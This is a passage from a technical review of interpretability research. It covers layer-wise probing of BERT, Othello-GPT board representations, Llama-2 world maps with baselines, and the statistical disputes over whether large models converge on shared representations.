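Tenney and colleagues saw the same progression in both statistics, from parts of speech through phrases, dependencies and semantic roles to coreference. This order was an average over many examples, and individual sentences could depart from it. In a sentence containing "he smoked toronto in the playoffs", the probes first labelled Toronto as a place and switched to an organisation, the sports team, only after identifying it as the thing being "smoked". Tenney and colleagues also warned that finding a pattern with a probe does not reveal how the network uses it.

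In *Does BERT Rediscover a Classical NLP Pipeline?*, Niu, Lu and Penn (2022) replaced visual inspection of the results with statistical tests. They correlated several summaries with the order of tasks in the classical pipeline.

| Summary of each task | Correlation with pipeline order | p-value |
|---|---:|---:|
| Centre of gravity | 0.32 | 0.44 |
| Expected layer | 0.93 | 0.0005 |
| Concentration of the gains in a few layers | −0.87 | 0.005 |
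| How steadily the gains shrink with depth | −0.79 | 0.02 |

Only the expected layer, one of the two original statistics, clearly produced the ordering. The test covered all eight tasks, including two that Tenney and colleagues had described as spread across nearly the whole network. Those two tasks may partly explain the weak correlation for the other statistic, the centre of gravity.

The expected layer is difficult to interpret because very different patterns can give the same value. If a task's entire gain comes at layer 3, its expected layer is 3. If 90% of the gain comes at layer 1 and 10% at layer 21, the expected layer is also 3, although layer 3 adds no gain. A task whose gains are spread evenly over all 24 layers has an expected layer of 12.5. A task can therefore look deep because its gains are spread out, and in the table, the tasks later in the pipeline had more evenly spread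 gains. For every task, the largest gain came within the first four layers, and for six of the eight it came at the first layer.

Niu and colleagues also call averaging layer numbers a statistical fallacy, because the numbers only show the order of the layers. The step from layer 1 to layer 2 may not be comparable to the step from layer 20 to layer 21. A difference of two layers therefore has no fixed interpretation, although the average is not meaningless.

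Each probe in the series can use everything available to the one before it, so its score should never be lower, but it often was. Tenney and colleagues attributed the drops to overfitting, which means that the gains reflect how well each probe generalises as well as what each layer contributes.

Jawahar and colleagues made a related claim, based on probes of single layers, that BERT represents surface features such as sentence length in its lower layers, syntax in the middle and meaning at the top. Niu and colleagues compared this order with the layer at which accuracy peaked for each of the ten tasks. The rank correlation was 0.60, but it dropped to 0.27 when they left out the two surface tasks. All three syntactic tasks and four of the five semantic ones peaked between layers 6 and 9. For some tasks, accuracy also barely differed between layers. For verb tense, the difference between layers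 6 and 11 was only 0.3 percentage points.

They then built a probe called GridLoc, which learns how much weight to give every layer and word position in each sentence. Its results were similar, with a rank correlation of 0.50 for all ten tasks and 0.13 without the surface tasks. They also varied between runs. In a task about swapped neighbouring words, the layer with the most weight varied across sentences with a standard deviation of 2.16 layers under one random seed and 0.78 under another. GridLoc also assumes that a layer's weight indicates its importance, which some researchers dispute.

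The evidence still supports a weaker version of the pipeline claim. Surface features are easiest to read from lower layers, and the gains for semantic tasks continue into higher layers than those for parts of speech. But this does not show that BERT finishes one kind of analysis before it starts the next. Niu and colleagues argue that the evidence fits equally well with surface, syntactic and semantic information running in parallel through all the layers, with the semantic information more evenly spread.

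Even the rough pattern may be specific to BERT. In *Not All Models Localize Linguistic Knowledge in the Same Place*, Fayyaz, Aghazadeh and colleagues (2021) found that ELECTRA, a related model with a different training objective, tends to encode linguistic knowledge in deeper layers. XLNet, another related model, does not show this tendency.

### The same problem in causal methods

Probes cannot show whether a network uses the information they detect, so researchers also intervene on the activations. In causal abstraction, a researcher proposes an algorithm and looks for a map that links its variables to the network's activations. Suppose the algorithm adds three numbers by first calculating V, the sum of the first two. V is 3 for the input 1, 2, 3 and 9 for the input 4, 5, 0. The researcher runs the network on the first input but replaces the part of the activations that the map assigns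 to V with the corresponding part from a run on the second. If the network uses the algorithm, it should now answer 9 + 3 = 12. Interchange intervention accuracy is the share of such swaps that produce the predicted answer.

In this test, the researcher has to learn the map from data, and the map can be too flexible, just as a probe can. This is true even though the network itself has to produce the answer, which makes the test look more demanding than probing. *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma* (2025) reports that when the map could be nonlinear, interchange intervention accuracies were over 80% in networks with random weights. These networks had never been trained, so they could not have learned the algorithm.

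A flexible map can succeed by running the algorithm itself. If the activations identify the input, the map can in principle recover all three numbers, calculate the algorithm's answer after the swap, and write back activations that make the later layers produce that answer. The paper concludes that causal abstraction is vacuous unless researchers restrict the map.

Most studies assume that networks encode variables linearly, and so restrict the probe to a linear map. This limits what the probe can calculate, but interpretability researchers are still trying to settle whether the encoding is linear. A linear probe will miss a variable that the network encodes nonlinearly, while a probe flexible enough to find that variable may also find it in a network that never learned the task.

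## World models in language models, tested with other probes and with randomised networks

In this literature, a world model is a network's internal representation of what a text describes, such as the board position that results from a list of moves or the locations of a list of named places. Probes supplied the main evidence for two well-known claims that networks have world models. One is about a network trained on the board game Othello, and the other is about maps of the world in Llama-2, a family of large language models.

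### A board that linear probes could not read

In Othello, two players take turns placing discs on an 8×8 board. A move is legal only if it traps a line of the opponent's discs between two of the player's own, and the trapped discs then change colour. A disc's colour therefore depends on who placed it and on later moves.

Li, Hopkins and colleagues (2022), in *Emergent World Representations*, trained an eight-layer transformer on 20 million random legal games of Othello. The network, Othello-GPT, received only lists of squares, such as C4, and never a board or the rules. Its top prediction for the next move was illegal 0.01% of the time, compared with 93.29% before training. Memorising games cannot explain this, because the error rate was still only 0.02% when the group picked one of the four possible opening moves and removed every game that began with it from the training data.

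They then trained probes to predict whether each square was black, white or empty. The table gives the lowest error rate across the layers.

| Probe | Trained network | Random weights |
|---|---:|---:|
| Linear | 20.4% | 26.7% |
| One hidden layer | 1.7% | 25.4% |

On the random network, the probe's hidden layer reduced the error by only about one percentage point. The flexible probe could not compute the board from the scrambled record of the moves in that network's activations, so its success on the trained network had to depend on something the network had learned in training. Because the linear probe did much worse on the trained network, Li and colleagues concluded that the network represented the board in an essentially nonlinear way.

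### Mine and yours

Nanda, Lee and Wattenberg (2023), in *Emergent Linear Representations in World Models of Self-Supervised Sequence Models*, changed the labels instead of the probe, labelling each disc as belonging to the player about to move ("mine") or to the opponent ("yours"). With these labels, a linear probe on the same network was up to 99.6% accurate. With black and white labels, their linear probe reached only 75.0% and the nonlinear one 98.7%.

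A short calculation shows why the labels matter so much. Suppose the activations contain two numbers. One, s, is +1 if the disc is mine and −1 if it is yours. The other, t, is +1 if Black is about to move and −1 if White is. The disc is black whenever s and t have the same sign. A linear probe calculates

as + bt + c

and answers "black" if the result is positive. To be right in both black cases, it needs a + b + c > 0 and −a − b + c > 0, which add up to 2c > 0. The two white cases need a − b + c < 0 and −a + b + c < 0, which add up to 2c < 0. No linear probe can meet all four conditions, but a probe with a hidden layer can.

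The linear probe's 75% accuracy fits this account. *How High Is 0.6?* (Garg, 2026) reports that about 46% of squares are empty at a typical point in a game. If the probe classified all of these correctly, it got the colour right on only about 54% of the occupied squares, little better than chance.

These results still support the claim that the network represents the board, but they contradict the claim that it does so nonlinearly. The probe's hidden layer had been converting "mine" and "yours" into black and white.

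The baselines from random networks agree less well. On random weights, the linear probe of Li and colleagues was right about 73% of the time, and the one reported by Nanda and colleagues was right 34% to 37% of the time. Always answering "empty" would be right more often than the second probe, so its low score probably reflects how Nanda and colleagues trained or scored it. An accuracy of 99.6% is far above both baselines.

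Other groups have since obtained similar results. *From States to Dynamics* (2026) reports accuracies of 99.4% to 99.5% for linear probes on the last three layers of an eight-layer Othello model. In *Revisiting the Othello World Model Hypothesis*, Yuan and Søgaard (2025) trained seven language models on Othello, including versions of Llama-2 and Qwen2.5. They report that an unsupervised method recovered the board layout with up to 99% accuracy, and that board features were similar across the models.

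### Does the network use the board?

Li and colleagues adjusted the activations by gradient descent until the probe's output changed for one square, such as from a white disc to a black one. They then compared the network's predicted moves with the legal moves on the altered board, counting both illegal moves it included and legal ones it missed. The network averaged 0.12 errors per case, compared with 2.68 without the intervention. On boards that no legal game could reach, it averaged 0.06, compared with 2.59. The training games cannot have included these boards, so memorised positions cannot explain the result.

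The linear directions allowed a much simpler edit. Nanda and colleagues added a multiple of the "mine", "yours" or "empty" direction d to the activations x at each layer:

x′ = x + αd.

Flipping a disc this way gave 0.10 errors on average, about as few as the gradient method. Erasing a disc gave 0.02, compared with 0.11 for the gradient method. Without an intervention, both tests gave about 2.7 errors.

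Linear directions also helped the group trace how the network computes the board. Attention heads move information from earlier positions in the sequence to later ones, including which squares players have already used. A probe could distinguish empty from occupied squares with 76.8% accuracy before the first set of heads and 98.9% after it. Some heads attend only to the current player's moves and others only to the opponent's, which fits the labels "mine" and "yours".

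Colours are harder to track because the network has to account for every flip. It cannot replay the game one move at a time, since that would take a layer for every move. A linear probe can read which discs have just flipped, and subtracting the "flipped" direction cut the average error from 1.686 to 0.486. *Automatically Finding Rule-Based Neurons in OthelloGPT* (2025) uses decision trees, short chains of yes-or-no questions, to describe what individual neurons respond to. It summarises earlier research as showing that the network first updates the board and then uses it to predict legal moves.

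That summary fits the opening better than the end of the game. Nanda and colleagues found that, from about move 30, the network had often identified all the legal moves at an earlier layer than the complete board. Few empty squares remain by then, and most are legal moves, so the network may be able to use shortcuts. Editing its representation of the board still changed its predictions in late positions, with only 0.112 errors on average, so it probably uses the board alongside other ways of finding legal moves.

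Training also affects how well a network represents the board. *Understanding the Emergence of Seemingly Useless Features in Next-Token Predictors* (2026) compares an ordinary Othello model with a "myopic" one, whose training does not reward computations at one move for helping to predict later moves. The myopic model represented the board much worse. It also predicted moves less accurately, and its training was unstable, so the comparison does not isolate the effect of looking ahead.

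### How much of the board follows from the moves alone

A random network is one baseline for these probes. Garg built another from the list of moves, without using a network at all. For each square, it records whether anyone has played there, who did and how long ago, but it never works out the flips. The accuracy that a small model can reach from this description is the floor. A perfect score is 1, because the moves fully determine the board, so the share of the remaining gap that a probe closes is

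(accuracy − floor) / (1 − floor).

| Labels and probe | Floor | Probe accuracy | Share of gap closed |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Black/white, linear | 0.80 | 0.74 | −30% |
| Black/white, nonlinear | 0.80 | 0.89 | 45% |
| Mine/yours, linear | 0.81 | 0.99 | 92% |

The linear probe for black and white did worse than a description that ignores flips, so its accuracy is no evidence that the network tracks flips. The linear probe for mine and yours is much stronger evidence that it does. Garg found that giving a linear probe the activations as well as the description raised its accuracy by 18 percentage points for mine and yours, but did not help for black and white.

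The share of the gap that the probe closes also depends on how it is estimated. Garg trained each probe on about 4,700 positions per square, fewer than in the original work, and the nonlinear probe reached 89% accuracy instead of about 98%. If the original accuracy had held on Garg's data, the probe would have closed about 91% of the gap, not 45%. The floor also depends on what the description includes. It was 0.62 when the description gave only the square and the move number, and including guesses about flips would raise it above 0.80.

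### Linear maps of the world

Gurnee and Tegmark (2023), in *Language Models Represent Space and Time*, tested whether Llama-2 contains a map. They ran the names of 39,585 places through versions of the model with 7 to 70 billion parameters and recorded the activations at the last token of each name. They then fitted a linear probe W that predicts latitude and longitude Y from the activations A by minimising

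‖Y − AW‖² + λ‖W‖².

The second term discourages large weights, and λ sets how strongly. They scored the probe on held-out places using R², the share of the variation in the coordinates that the probe predicts. A perfect probe scores 1, and one that always predicts the average location scores 0.

The linear probe scored 0.88 on the smallest model and 0.91 on the largest. A nonlinear probe raised these scores only to 0.90 and 0.93. Unlike in the first Othello study, changing the probe's capacity made little difference, and Gurnee and Tegmark took this as strong evidence that the map is linear.

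They also raised the important objection that the map could be in the probe rather than in the activations. If the activations contained no coordinates, only a separate feature for each country, the probe could set the weight on each feature to that country's average latitude. It would then put every place at the centre of its country and could still score well.

To test this, Gurnee and Tegmark left one country at a time out of the probe's training data. They measured the error for a place as the share of all places whose predicted positions were closer to its true location than its own prediction was. Random predictions would give an average error of 0.5. For the largest model, the average error was 0.071 when the training data included other places in the same country and 0.164 when it did not. The probe tended to put held-out countries in the right direction relative to others but in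 the wrong absolute position. They called this weak evidence that the model itself represents location, because features for larger regions could produce the same pattern.

### The same probe on randomised blocks

*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* repeats the world-map test on pythia-160m, a language model with 160 million parameters. Probes on its embeddings, the lists of numbers that represent tokens before any layer processes them, already reached an R² of about 0.45. The first question is therefore what the model's layers, or blocks, add.

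To answer this question, the paper's experiment kept the trained embeddings and gave the blocks random weights, 100 times. With the random blocks, R² fell to about 0.38 by the last layer. The trained blocks improved it slightly, and by the last layers their score was well above the random ones, with a Z of about 25. Z is the trained model's score minus the average random score, divided by the standard deviation of the random scores.

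A Z of 25 makes chance a very poor explanation, but it doesn't mean the blocks add much geographic information. A difference of 0.10 in R² would give a Z of 25 if the random scores had a standard deviation of 0.004, but only 2.5 if the standard deviation were 0.04. The random blocks also damage what was in the embeddings, so part of the trained model's lead comes from preserving it. 0.45 is a more demanding baseline than 0.38 for a claim about what the blocks add.

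*Symmetry in language statistics shapes the geometry of model representations* (2026) offers an explanation for why token embeddings contain geography, based on which words occur together. In a simplified model of these statistics, it proves that a linear probe can recover coordinates from word embeddings under certain conditions, and it confirms the predicted pattern on embeddings trained on Wikipedia. The structure does not depend on the related words occurring with each other. When the researchers removed all the counts of months occurring with other months, the months still formed a circle in the correct order, because how often they occurred with other words was enough to produce it.

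### Sentiment and grammar in a randomised BERT

The same paper applies the test to BERT. A linear probe classified film reviews as positive or negative, using activations averaged over each text. It did much better than random guessing at every layer of the trained model, but the test could not distinguish its results at any layer from those obtained with 100 copies of BERT with random weights. The trained model's relative advantage did grow in the later layers. For parts of speech, only the middle layers of the trained model beat the random copies.

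This does not show that the other layers lack the information. Even a random embedding gives a word such as "awful" its own list of numbers, and the random layers mix these numbers with others without erasing them. The average over a review containing "awful" therefore still shifts in a way that depends on the word, and a probe trained on labelled reviews can learn that this shift goes with a negative opinion. Parts of speech pose the same problem because a probe can memorise a tag for each word, as Hewitt and Liang's control tasks showed.

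A trained network could score about as well as a randomised one while representing the reviewer's opinion differently. The test can show only that training did not measurably improve a linear probe's accuracy on these reviews. The experiment used 1,000 reviews. If they are independent, an accuracy of around 75% has a standard error of about 1.4 percentage points, so the experiment could easily miss a small improvement.

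Baselines differ in what they leave intact, and so in what a higher score on the trained network can show.

| Baseline | What it leaves intact | What beating it shows |
|---|---|---|
| Most common label | Only the label frequencies | The activations carry some information about the label, perhaps just which words occurred |
| All weights random | The input and the architecture | Training made the property easier for this probe to read |
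| Only the blocks random | The trained embeddings as well | The trained blocks preserve or add something that random blocks do not |
| Shuffled labels | The trained network and its activations | The true labels are related to the activations |
| Features of the text | Whatever the chosen features capture | The probe can get more from the activations than from those features |

None of these baselines shows that the network uses the property, and some are useless for particular probes. For example, *The Dead Salmons* suggests randomly rotating the activations, but the linear probe used for the maps would score exactly the same after a rotation, because its weights can be rotated to match. Rotation is better suited to testing claims about single neurons, whose activations do change.

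### Larger models

BERT and pythia-160m are tiny by current standards, and Gurnee and Tegmark's scores rose with model size. Comparing trained and random weights has also given a much clearer result on at least one larger model. *Probing the Geometry of Truth* (2025) trained probes to separate true from false statements about animals. The score was the probability that a probe ranks a true statement above a false one, so 0.5 is chance. Four kinds of probe all scored 1.0 on the trained Llama-3.1-8B, but only between 0.50 and 0.58 on the same model with random weights.

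The difference from the sentiment result probably has more to do with the task than with model size. A review's sentiment can largely be predicted from its words, but the same words can appear in true and false statements. Garg found that a model using only the wording was close to chance on most of the truth datasets tested. On two datasets comparing numbers, however, that model reached 97% and 99% accuracy, so even a perfect probe on them would reveal little about the network.

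For the maps, researchers have tested larger models against baselines built from text. Garg counted the two-, three- and four-letter sequences in each place name and predicted the coordinates from the counts. Spelling can reveal the local language, and some names in the data include a state, as in "Iowa's Dallas County". The last column uses the Othello formula, with R² in place of accuracy.

| Places | Spelling alone, R² | Llama-2, 7B / 70B, R² | Share of gap closed |
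|---|---:|---:|---:|
| World | 0.61 | 0.88 / 0.91 | 70% / 77% |
| United States | 0.46 | 0.80 / 0.86 | 63% / 75% |
| New York City | 0.33 | 0.22 / 0.36 | −17% / 4% |

The world and US maps clearly reflect more than the spelling of place names. For New York, the larger model's score is within the margin of error of the spelling baseline, and the smaller model's score is below the baseline. Gurnee and Tegmark had suggested that large enough models might form detailed maps of individual cities, partly because the largest model did best on New York. That model might instead have done best because it makes better use of borough names and street numbers.

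Barenholtz (2026), in *World Properties without World Models*, used as the baseline static word vectors, such as those of fastText, which are learned from the words that tend to appear near each word. Averaging the vectors for the words in a place name gave an R² of 0.50 to 0.59 on the original world data, no better than spelling. Llama-2 still did much better, but most of its advantage came from putting places in the right country. To compare places within countries, Barenholtz subtracted each country's average from the true and predicted coordinates and correlated the remainders. Every method, including the language models, ordered places poorly within countries. This is close to the objection Gurnee and Tegmark had raised, that the model represents which country a place is in and the probe learns where the countries are.

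Barenholtz then used vectors for individual Wikipedia articles instead of words. Probes predicted coordinates as well from these vectors as from the language model Pythia-2.8B. The comparison favours the static vectors in one respect, because each is already tied to the correct place, whereas the language model has to identify the place from its name alone. Static vectors contain a good deal of geographical information, so their success counts against the inference that a decodable map must go beyond associations between words. It does not show that language models lack geographical knowledge.

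The evidence that the model uses its map is also less direct than for Othello. Gurnee and Tegmark found single neurons in Llama-2 whose activity tracked location or time, including one that correlated at 0.77 with the release dates of songs, films and books. When they fixed that neuron's activation at different values, the 7-billion-parameter model predicted different decades for a famous song, film and book. The experiment showed that the neuron can influence a predicted date, but it did not test whether moving a city's representation along the probe's latitude direction changes what the model writes about the city.

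## Whether large models converge on the same representation

The claims about Othello boards and world maps each concern what a single network represents. *The Platonic Representation Hypothesis* (Huh, Cheung and colleagues, 2024) makes a much broader claim, proposing that networks trained on different data, for different purposes, are converging on a shared statistical model of reality. The name comes from Plato's allegory of the cave, in which prisoners see only the shadows of real objects. Images and text are the shadows, and a good enough network trained on either would recover the world that casts them.

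Other researchers have since disputed the claim, mostly by changing how they measure the similarity between two networks.

### The original evidence

Two networks rarely have matching units, or even the same number of units, so researchers compare which inputs have similar activations in each network. Huh and colleagues first did this for 78 vision models on 1,000 photographs of places. The models were scored on 19 classification tasks, and those that performed well on more tasks had representations more similar to one another.

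They then gave vision models 1,024 images from Wikipedia and gave language models the captions. They tested whether images with similar activations in a vision model also had captions with similar activations in a language model. This agreement rose roughly in line with how well the language models predicted text.

A mathematical argument supports the idea under simplifying assumptions. Suppose images and text both preserve all the information about a series of events, and each network learns which observations tend to occur close together. The ideal networks for images and text then assign the same similarity to every pair of events, up to a constant. Real captions leave out most of what an image shows, and Huh and colleagues suggested that this limits how much image and text models can agree. The models did agree more when the captions were longer.

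The highest score between a vision model and a language model was only 0.16 out of a maximum of 1. Huh and colleagues left open whether the remaining gap was noise or a sign of major differences.

### CKA and neighbour overlap

Centered kernel alignment (CKA) compares the similarities between all pairs of inputs. For each network, the researcher subtracts the average activation and calculates the inner product of every pair of activation vectors, which means multiplying matching coordinates and adding up the results. This gives a table of similarities K for one network and a table L for the other. Linear CKA is

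Σᵢⱼ KᵢⱼLᵢⱼ / √(Σᵢⱼ Kᵢⱼ² · Σᵢⱼ Lᵢⱼ²).

Suppose each network has a single unit, and the first network's activations for four inputs are 1, 1, −1 and −1. If the second network's activations are the same, CKA is 1. If they are 1, −1, 1 and −1, the second network groups the inputs differently and CKA is 0. If they are 1, 1, 1 and −1, the networks differ on one input and CKA is 0.33.

Mutual k-nearest-neighbour overlap depends only on which inputs are closest. If N_X(i) is the set of the k nearest neighbours of input i in one network and N_Y(i) is the set in the other, the score is

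(1/n) Σᵢ |N_X(i) ∩ N_Y(i)| / k.

Huh and colleagues used k = 10, so a score of 0.16 means that an image and its caption shared on average 1.6 of their ten nearest neighbours. Stretching the large distances in one network would change CKA but not this score.

"The Platonic Representation Hypothesis" adopted neighbour overlap after CKA had shown only a very weak trend towards convergence, even between models of the same kind. The paper argues that the exact similarity of unrelated things, such as an orange and Bill Gates, may not matter. The trend also became clearer with fewer neighbours. The paper reports all this openly, but a trend needs more support when the measure was chosen after another had shown it only weakly.

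### Why unrelated representations can score high

Two representations that have nothing to do with each other can have a high CKA. Suppose both consist of independent random numbers from a normal distribution with variance 1, with d units and n inputs. In each table, the similarity of an input to itself is about d. The similarity of two different inputs averages zero, but its square averages d. The squares in one table therefore add up to about

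nd² + n²d.

When we multiply the two tables entry by entry, the products for different inputs cancel out on average. The products for each input with itself do not, because both entries are about d. They add up to nd², so

CKA ≈ nd² / (nd² + n²d) = d / (n + d).

Two unrelated representations would score 0.5 when each has as many units as there are inputs, and 0.8 when each has four times as many, as with a width of 4,096 and 1,024 inputs. The score is high because every input resembles itself in both networks, which is true whether or not the networks agree.

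Gröger, Wen and Brbić (2026), in *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis*, call this the width confounder. Larger models tend to be wider, so their CKA can rise even if they are no more alike. Gröger et al. also prove that the problem persists when the representations do share structure. If the true CKA is 0.25, the calculation above gives an expected score of about 0.63 when d = n and 0.85 when d = 4n.

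Neighbour overlap has a much lower chance level. If the two networks are unrelated, each of an input's k neighbours in one network has a k/(n − 1) chance of also being a neighbour in the other. With ten neighbours and 1,024 inputs, the expected score is 10/1,023, or about 0.01, regardless of the networks' width.

Depth is a second source of inflation. No one knows in advance which layers of two networks should match, so Huh and colleagues compared every layer of one with every layer of the other and reported the highest score. A 24-layer model and a 32-layer model have 768 pairs of layers. The highest of 768 chance scores will usually be higher than the highest of 100, so deeper models can look more similar because they have more pairs to compare.

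### Calibration by shuffling the pairs

Gröger and colleagues corrected for both problems with a null model in which images and captions no longer belong together.

1. Shuffle the captions, using the same order for every layer of the language model.
2. Recalculate the score for every pair of layers and keep the highest.
3. Repeat this a few hundred times and find the threshold c that only about 5% of the scores exceed.
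4. Convert the real score s to (s − c)/(1 − c), or to zero if s is below c.

For a single pair of layers, this method works well on the random representations described above. If the true CKA is 0.25, the raw scores of 0.63 and 0.85 both become about 0.25, because the thresholds are close to 0.5 and 0.8. In simulations with unrelated data, the method raised false alarms no more than 5% of the time.

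Gröger and colleagues then repeated the original comparison on 204 pairs of vision and language models. The table shows how strongly each score correlated with the language model's rank in predicting text. Debiased CKA already removes the contribution of each input's similarity to itself. Procrustes similarity measures how closely two sets of activations match after the best possible rotation. Gröger and colleagues calculated it for a smaller set of models.

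| Score | Before calibration | After calibration |
|---|---:|---:|
| Linear CKA | 0.86 | 0.45 |
| CKA with a Gaussian kernel | 0.83 | 0.35 |
| Debiased CKA | 0.65 | −0.01 |
| Procrustes similarity | 0.89 | 0.39 |
| Neighbour overlap, k = 10 | 0.85 | 0.84 |
| Neighbour overlap, k = 100 | 0.79 | 0.79 |

Gröger and colleagues concluded that the apparent convergence in global measures largely disappears, while the convergence in neighbour overlap remains. They therefore proposed an "Aristotelian" hypothesis, in which networks converge on shared local neighbourhoods. This claim is weaker than the Platonic one, because two networks that agreed on all distances would also agree on neighbours. They say that it refines the original hypothesis rather than refutes it.

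All 204 pairs still had a CKA significantly above chance, so the models share some global structure. The dispute is about whether they share more of it as they improve. Neighbour overlap kept its trend, as expected, because its chance level is nearly the same for every pair of models. Calibration therefore subtracts nearly the same amount from each score and can hardly change their order.

### Calibrating a maximum can remove a real trend

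Shi, Han and colleagues (2026), in *From Plato to Aristotle*, argue that the calibration itself may have removed the trend in CKA. The chance level of CKA differs between layers, and depends on how many directions the activations vary along. If R_X and R_Y are the effective numbers of directions in the two layers, the average CKA after shuffling is exactly

√(R_X R_Y) / (n − 1).

For the random representations above, R is about nd/(n + d), which again gives d/(n + d). Real activations usually vary mainly along fewer directions, so their chance level is lower than their width alone would suggest.

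A problem arises when the layer with the highest chance level is not the layer with the highest real score. In the made-up example below, each model has two layers. As the language model grows, layer A becomes more similar to a vision model, while layer B mostly gains directions and so has a higher chance level. The chance levels serve as thresholds.

| | Small model | Large model |
|---|---:|---:|
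| Layer A, raw score / chance level | 0.40 / 0.10 | 0.50 / 0.10 |
| Layer B, raw score / chance level | 0.30 / 0.20 | 0.45 / 0.40 |
| Highest raw score | 0.40 | 0.50 |
| Highest score after calibration | 0.25 | 0.17 |
| Layer A calibrated by itself | 0.33 | 0.44 |

The highest raw score comes from layer A, but the threshold comes from layer B. Calibration then makes the large model look less similar than the small one, even though layer A improved by any measure. The procedure is still a valid test of whether two models have anything in common, but it is less suitable for comparing how much different models share.

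Shi and colleagues looked for this effect in four families of language models. They measured the trend as the rank correlation between model size and CKA, averaged over 17 vision models.

| Family | Highest raw CKA | After calibration |
|---|---:|---:|
| BLOOMZ | 0.89 | −0.02 |
| LLaMA-1 | 0.68 | −0.85 |
| OpenLLaMA | 0.88 | 0.18 |
| Pythia | 0.93 | 0.89 |

The trend remained only in Pythia, where the raw score rose about four times as fast as the threshold. In the other families, the highest chance level grew at least as fast as the raw score. For three of the families, the group had forecast the thresholds from each model's activations before calculating any similarity scores for the new models. Combined with the raw scores, these forecasts were precise enough to predict which of two models would score higher after calibration in 352 of 357 Pythia comparisons, and all 352 predictions were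 correct.

When Shi and colleagues compared fixed layers, either halfway through each network or at the end, the calibrated trend had the same sign as the raw one in all four families. They conclude that global convergence remains an open question. Fixed layers avoid the problem with the maximum, but they may not be the layers where the two networks are most alike.

The explanation does not account for every result. Shi and colleagues expected the LLaMA-1 trend to keep its sign if they calibrated each pair of layers before taking the maximum, but it still reversed, to −0.88. They also predicted a drop for Pythia that did not occur. In addition, LLaMA-1 and OpenLLaMA have only three sizes each, which can be ordered in only six ways, so no trend within either family can have an exact p-value below 1/6.

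The results for debiased CKA are hard to reconcile. Its chance level is zero for every pair of layers, and with 1,024 inputs the typical chance deviation is only about 0.0014, so calibration should subtract little. Shi and colleagues found that calibration changed the trends by at most 0.06, but Gröger and colleagues found that it reduced the correlation from 0.65 to −0.01. One group measured trends within model families and the other across all models, which may explain part of the difference.

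Shi and colleagues also found that how the activations are prepared can reverse a trend before anyone takes a maximum. Language models often have a few units with extreme values, which can dominate the similarity between two inputs. Huh and colleagues limited these values and scaled each activation vector to length 1. With the same preparation, the trends at the middle layer of the BLOOMZ models were 0.70 for CKA and 0.84 for neighbour overlap, but with scaling alone they were −1.00 and −0.92. So in this family, neighbour overlap is robust to calibration but not to how a few extreme values are handled.

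### Neighbours, spanning trees and distances

Gröger and colleagues compared a local measure based on which inputs are neighbours with global measures based on numerical similarities. *What Converges in the Platonic Representation Hypothesis?* (You, Jang and colleagues, 2026) pointed out that this comparison changes two things at once, so the contrast might be between local and global structure, or between which inputs are related and how far apart they are.

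To separate the two, You and colleagues built a global measure that does not depend on exact distances. It uses minimum spanning trees, which connect all n inputs using n − 1 links with the smallest possible total length. The score is the share of links that appear in both networks' trees. After calibration, this overlap rose with model size much as neighbour overlap did, and the two scores had a rank correlation of 0.968 across the 204 pairs. They concluded that convergence extends beyond local neighbourhoods.

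Shi and colleagues reply that the two scores agree because they mostly count the same links. The shortest link from an input to the rest of the tree is the one to its nearest neighbour, so every minimum spanning tree contains that link. These nearest-neighbour links make up at least half of the tree, even though two inputs can be each other's nearest neighbours and share a link. In the models Shi and colleagues studied, these links made up about 85% of each tree and 88% of the links that two trees had in common.

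The remaining links connect separate groups of neighbours, so they provide evidence about larger structure. At least 93% of the pairs of vision and language models shared more of these links than expected by chance. But the researchers could not establish that this overlap grows with model size. The spanning trees therefore support some shared structure beyond nearest neighbours, but add little evidence that models are converging on it.

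You and colleagues also tested whether the networks agree on distances. They gave each shared link a weight of

exp(−|ln(a/b)|/τ),

where a and b are the link's lengths in the two networks after rescaling, and τ sets the tolerance. If the lengths differ by 10%, the weight is 0.91 at τ = 1, 0.39 at τ = 0.1 and 0.00007 at τ = 0.01.

When You et al. tightened the tolerance through three values, neighbour overlap fell to 86%, 39% and 6% of its original level, and the overlap of spanning trees fell almost identically. The trend with model size also weakened. They concluded that networks converge much more on which inputs are related than on the distances between them.

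The 6% figure makes the disagreement look larger than it is. All three percentages are close to what we would expect if the lengths differed by about 16% on average, assuming the differences follow an exponential distribution. At the strictest of these settings, a 1% difference reduces a link's weight to 0.37. The weaker trend is also hard to interpret, because the score then depends on a few very close matches and becomes noisier.

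Gröger and colleagues had reached a similar conclusion about distances using CKA with a very narrow Gaussian kernel (width 0.1). Raw scores were near 1, but calibration reduced them to about zero. This test may have been unable to detect agreement. In the original data, the average cosine similarity between an image and its nearest neighbour in one vision model was 0.80, which corresponds to a squared distance of 0.4 between vectors of length 1. A kernel of width 0.1 gives such a pair a similarity of about two billionths. If the vectors had length 1, as in the original protocol, different inputs had almost no similarity under this kernel. At a width of 0.5, the pair's similarity would be 0.45, and Gröger and colleagues did find significant agreement at that width.

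### Larger test sets

Ten neighbours out of 1,024 are the closest 1% of the test set, which may not be very close. *Back into Plato's Cave* (Koepke, Zverev and colleagues, 2026) illustrates this with a photograph of a car. In a small collection, the nearest image and the nearest caption may both belong to the only other car. In a large one, the vision model's nearest neighbour can be a car photographed from the same angle, while the language model's is a caption that names the same make. Both matches are better than in the small collection, but they now belong to different cars.

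Koepke and colleagues expanded the collection from 1,024 to 15 million captioned images. Neighbour overlap between a vision model and a language model fell from 0.135 to 0.008 with ten neighbours, and from 0.058 to 0.001 with one. In the larger collections, many of the remaining matches were near-duplicates that the group had failed to remove. The overlap stayed stable when they instead used the nearest 1% of the collection as neighbours at every size.

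The trend with language-model quality also depended on the number of neighbours compared. In a collection of one million items, the trend disappeared with the ten nearest neighbours and returned with the nearest 1%. Koepke and colleagues therefore describe the shared structure as coarse, even in the neighbourhoods that the Aristotelian hypothesis calls local.

They deny that the fall is an artifact of the measure, because pairs of vision models and pairs of language models kept an overlap of 0.35 to 0.62 in the larger collections. Shi and colleagues attribute at least part of the fall to a change of scale. An input drops out of the shared neighbours when it lies inside the boundary set by the tenth neighbour in one network and outside it in the other. In a larger collection the tenth neighbour is closer, so a smaller difference between the networks can push an input across the boundary. Keeping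 the same scale in a collection of 15 million would require about 146,000 neighbours instead of ten.

In the group's own measurements, the median overlap between vision and language models with ten neighbours fell from 0.091 to 0.0085 as the number of images rose from 256 to 16,384. That is about an 11-fold fall, whereas chance overlap would have fallen 64-fold. Overlap between different vision models fell much less, and overlap between copies of one language model trained from different random starts hardly changed. When the group kept the number of neighbours proportional to the number of images, the median results for 10 and 100 neighbours differed by at most 4%.

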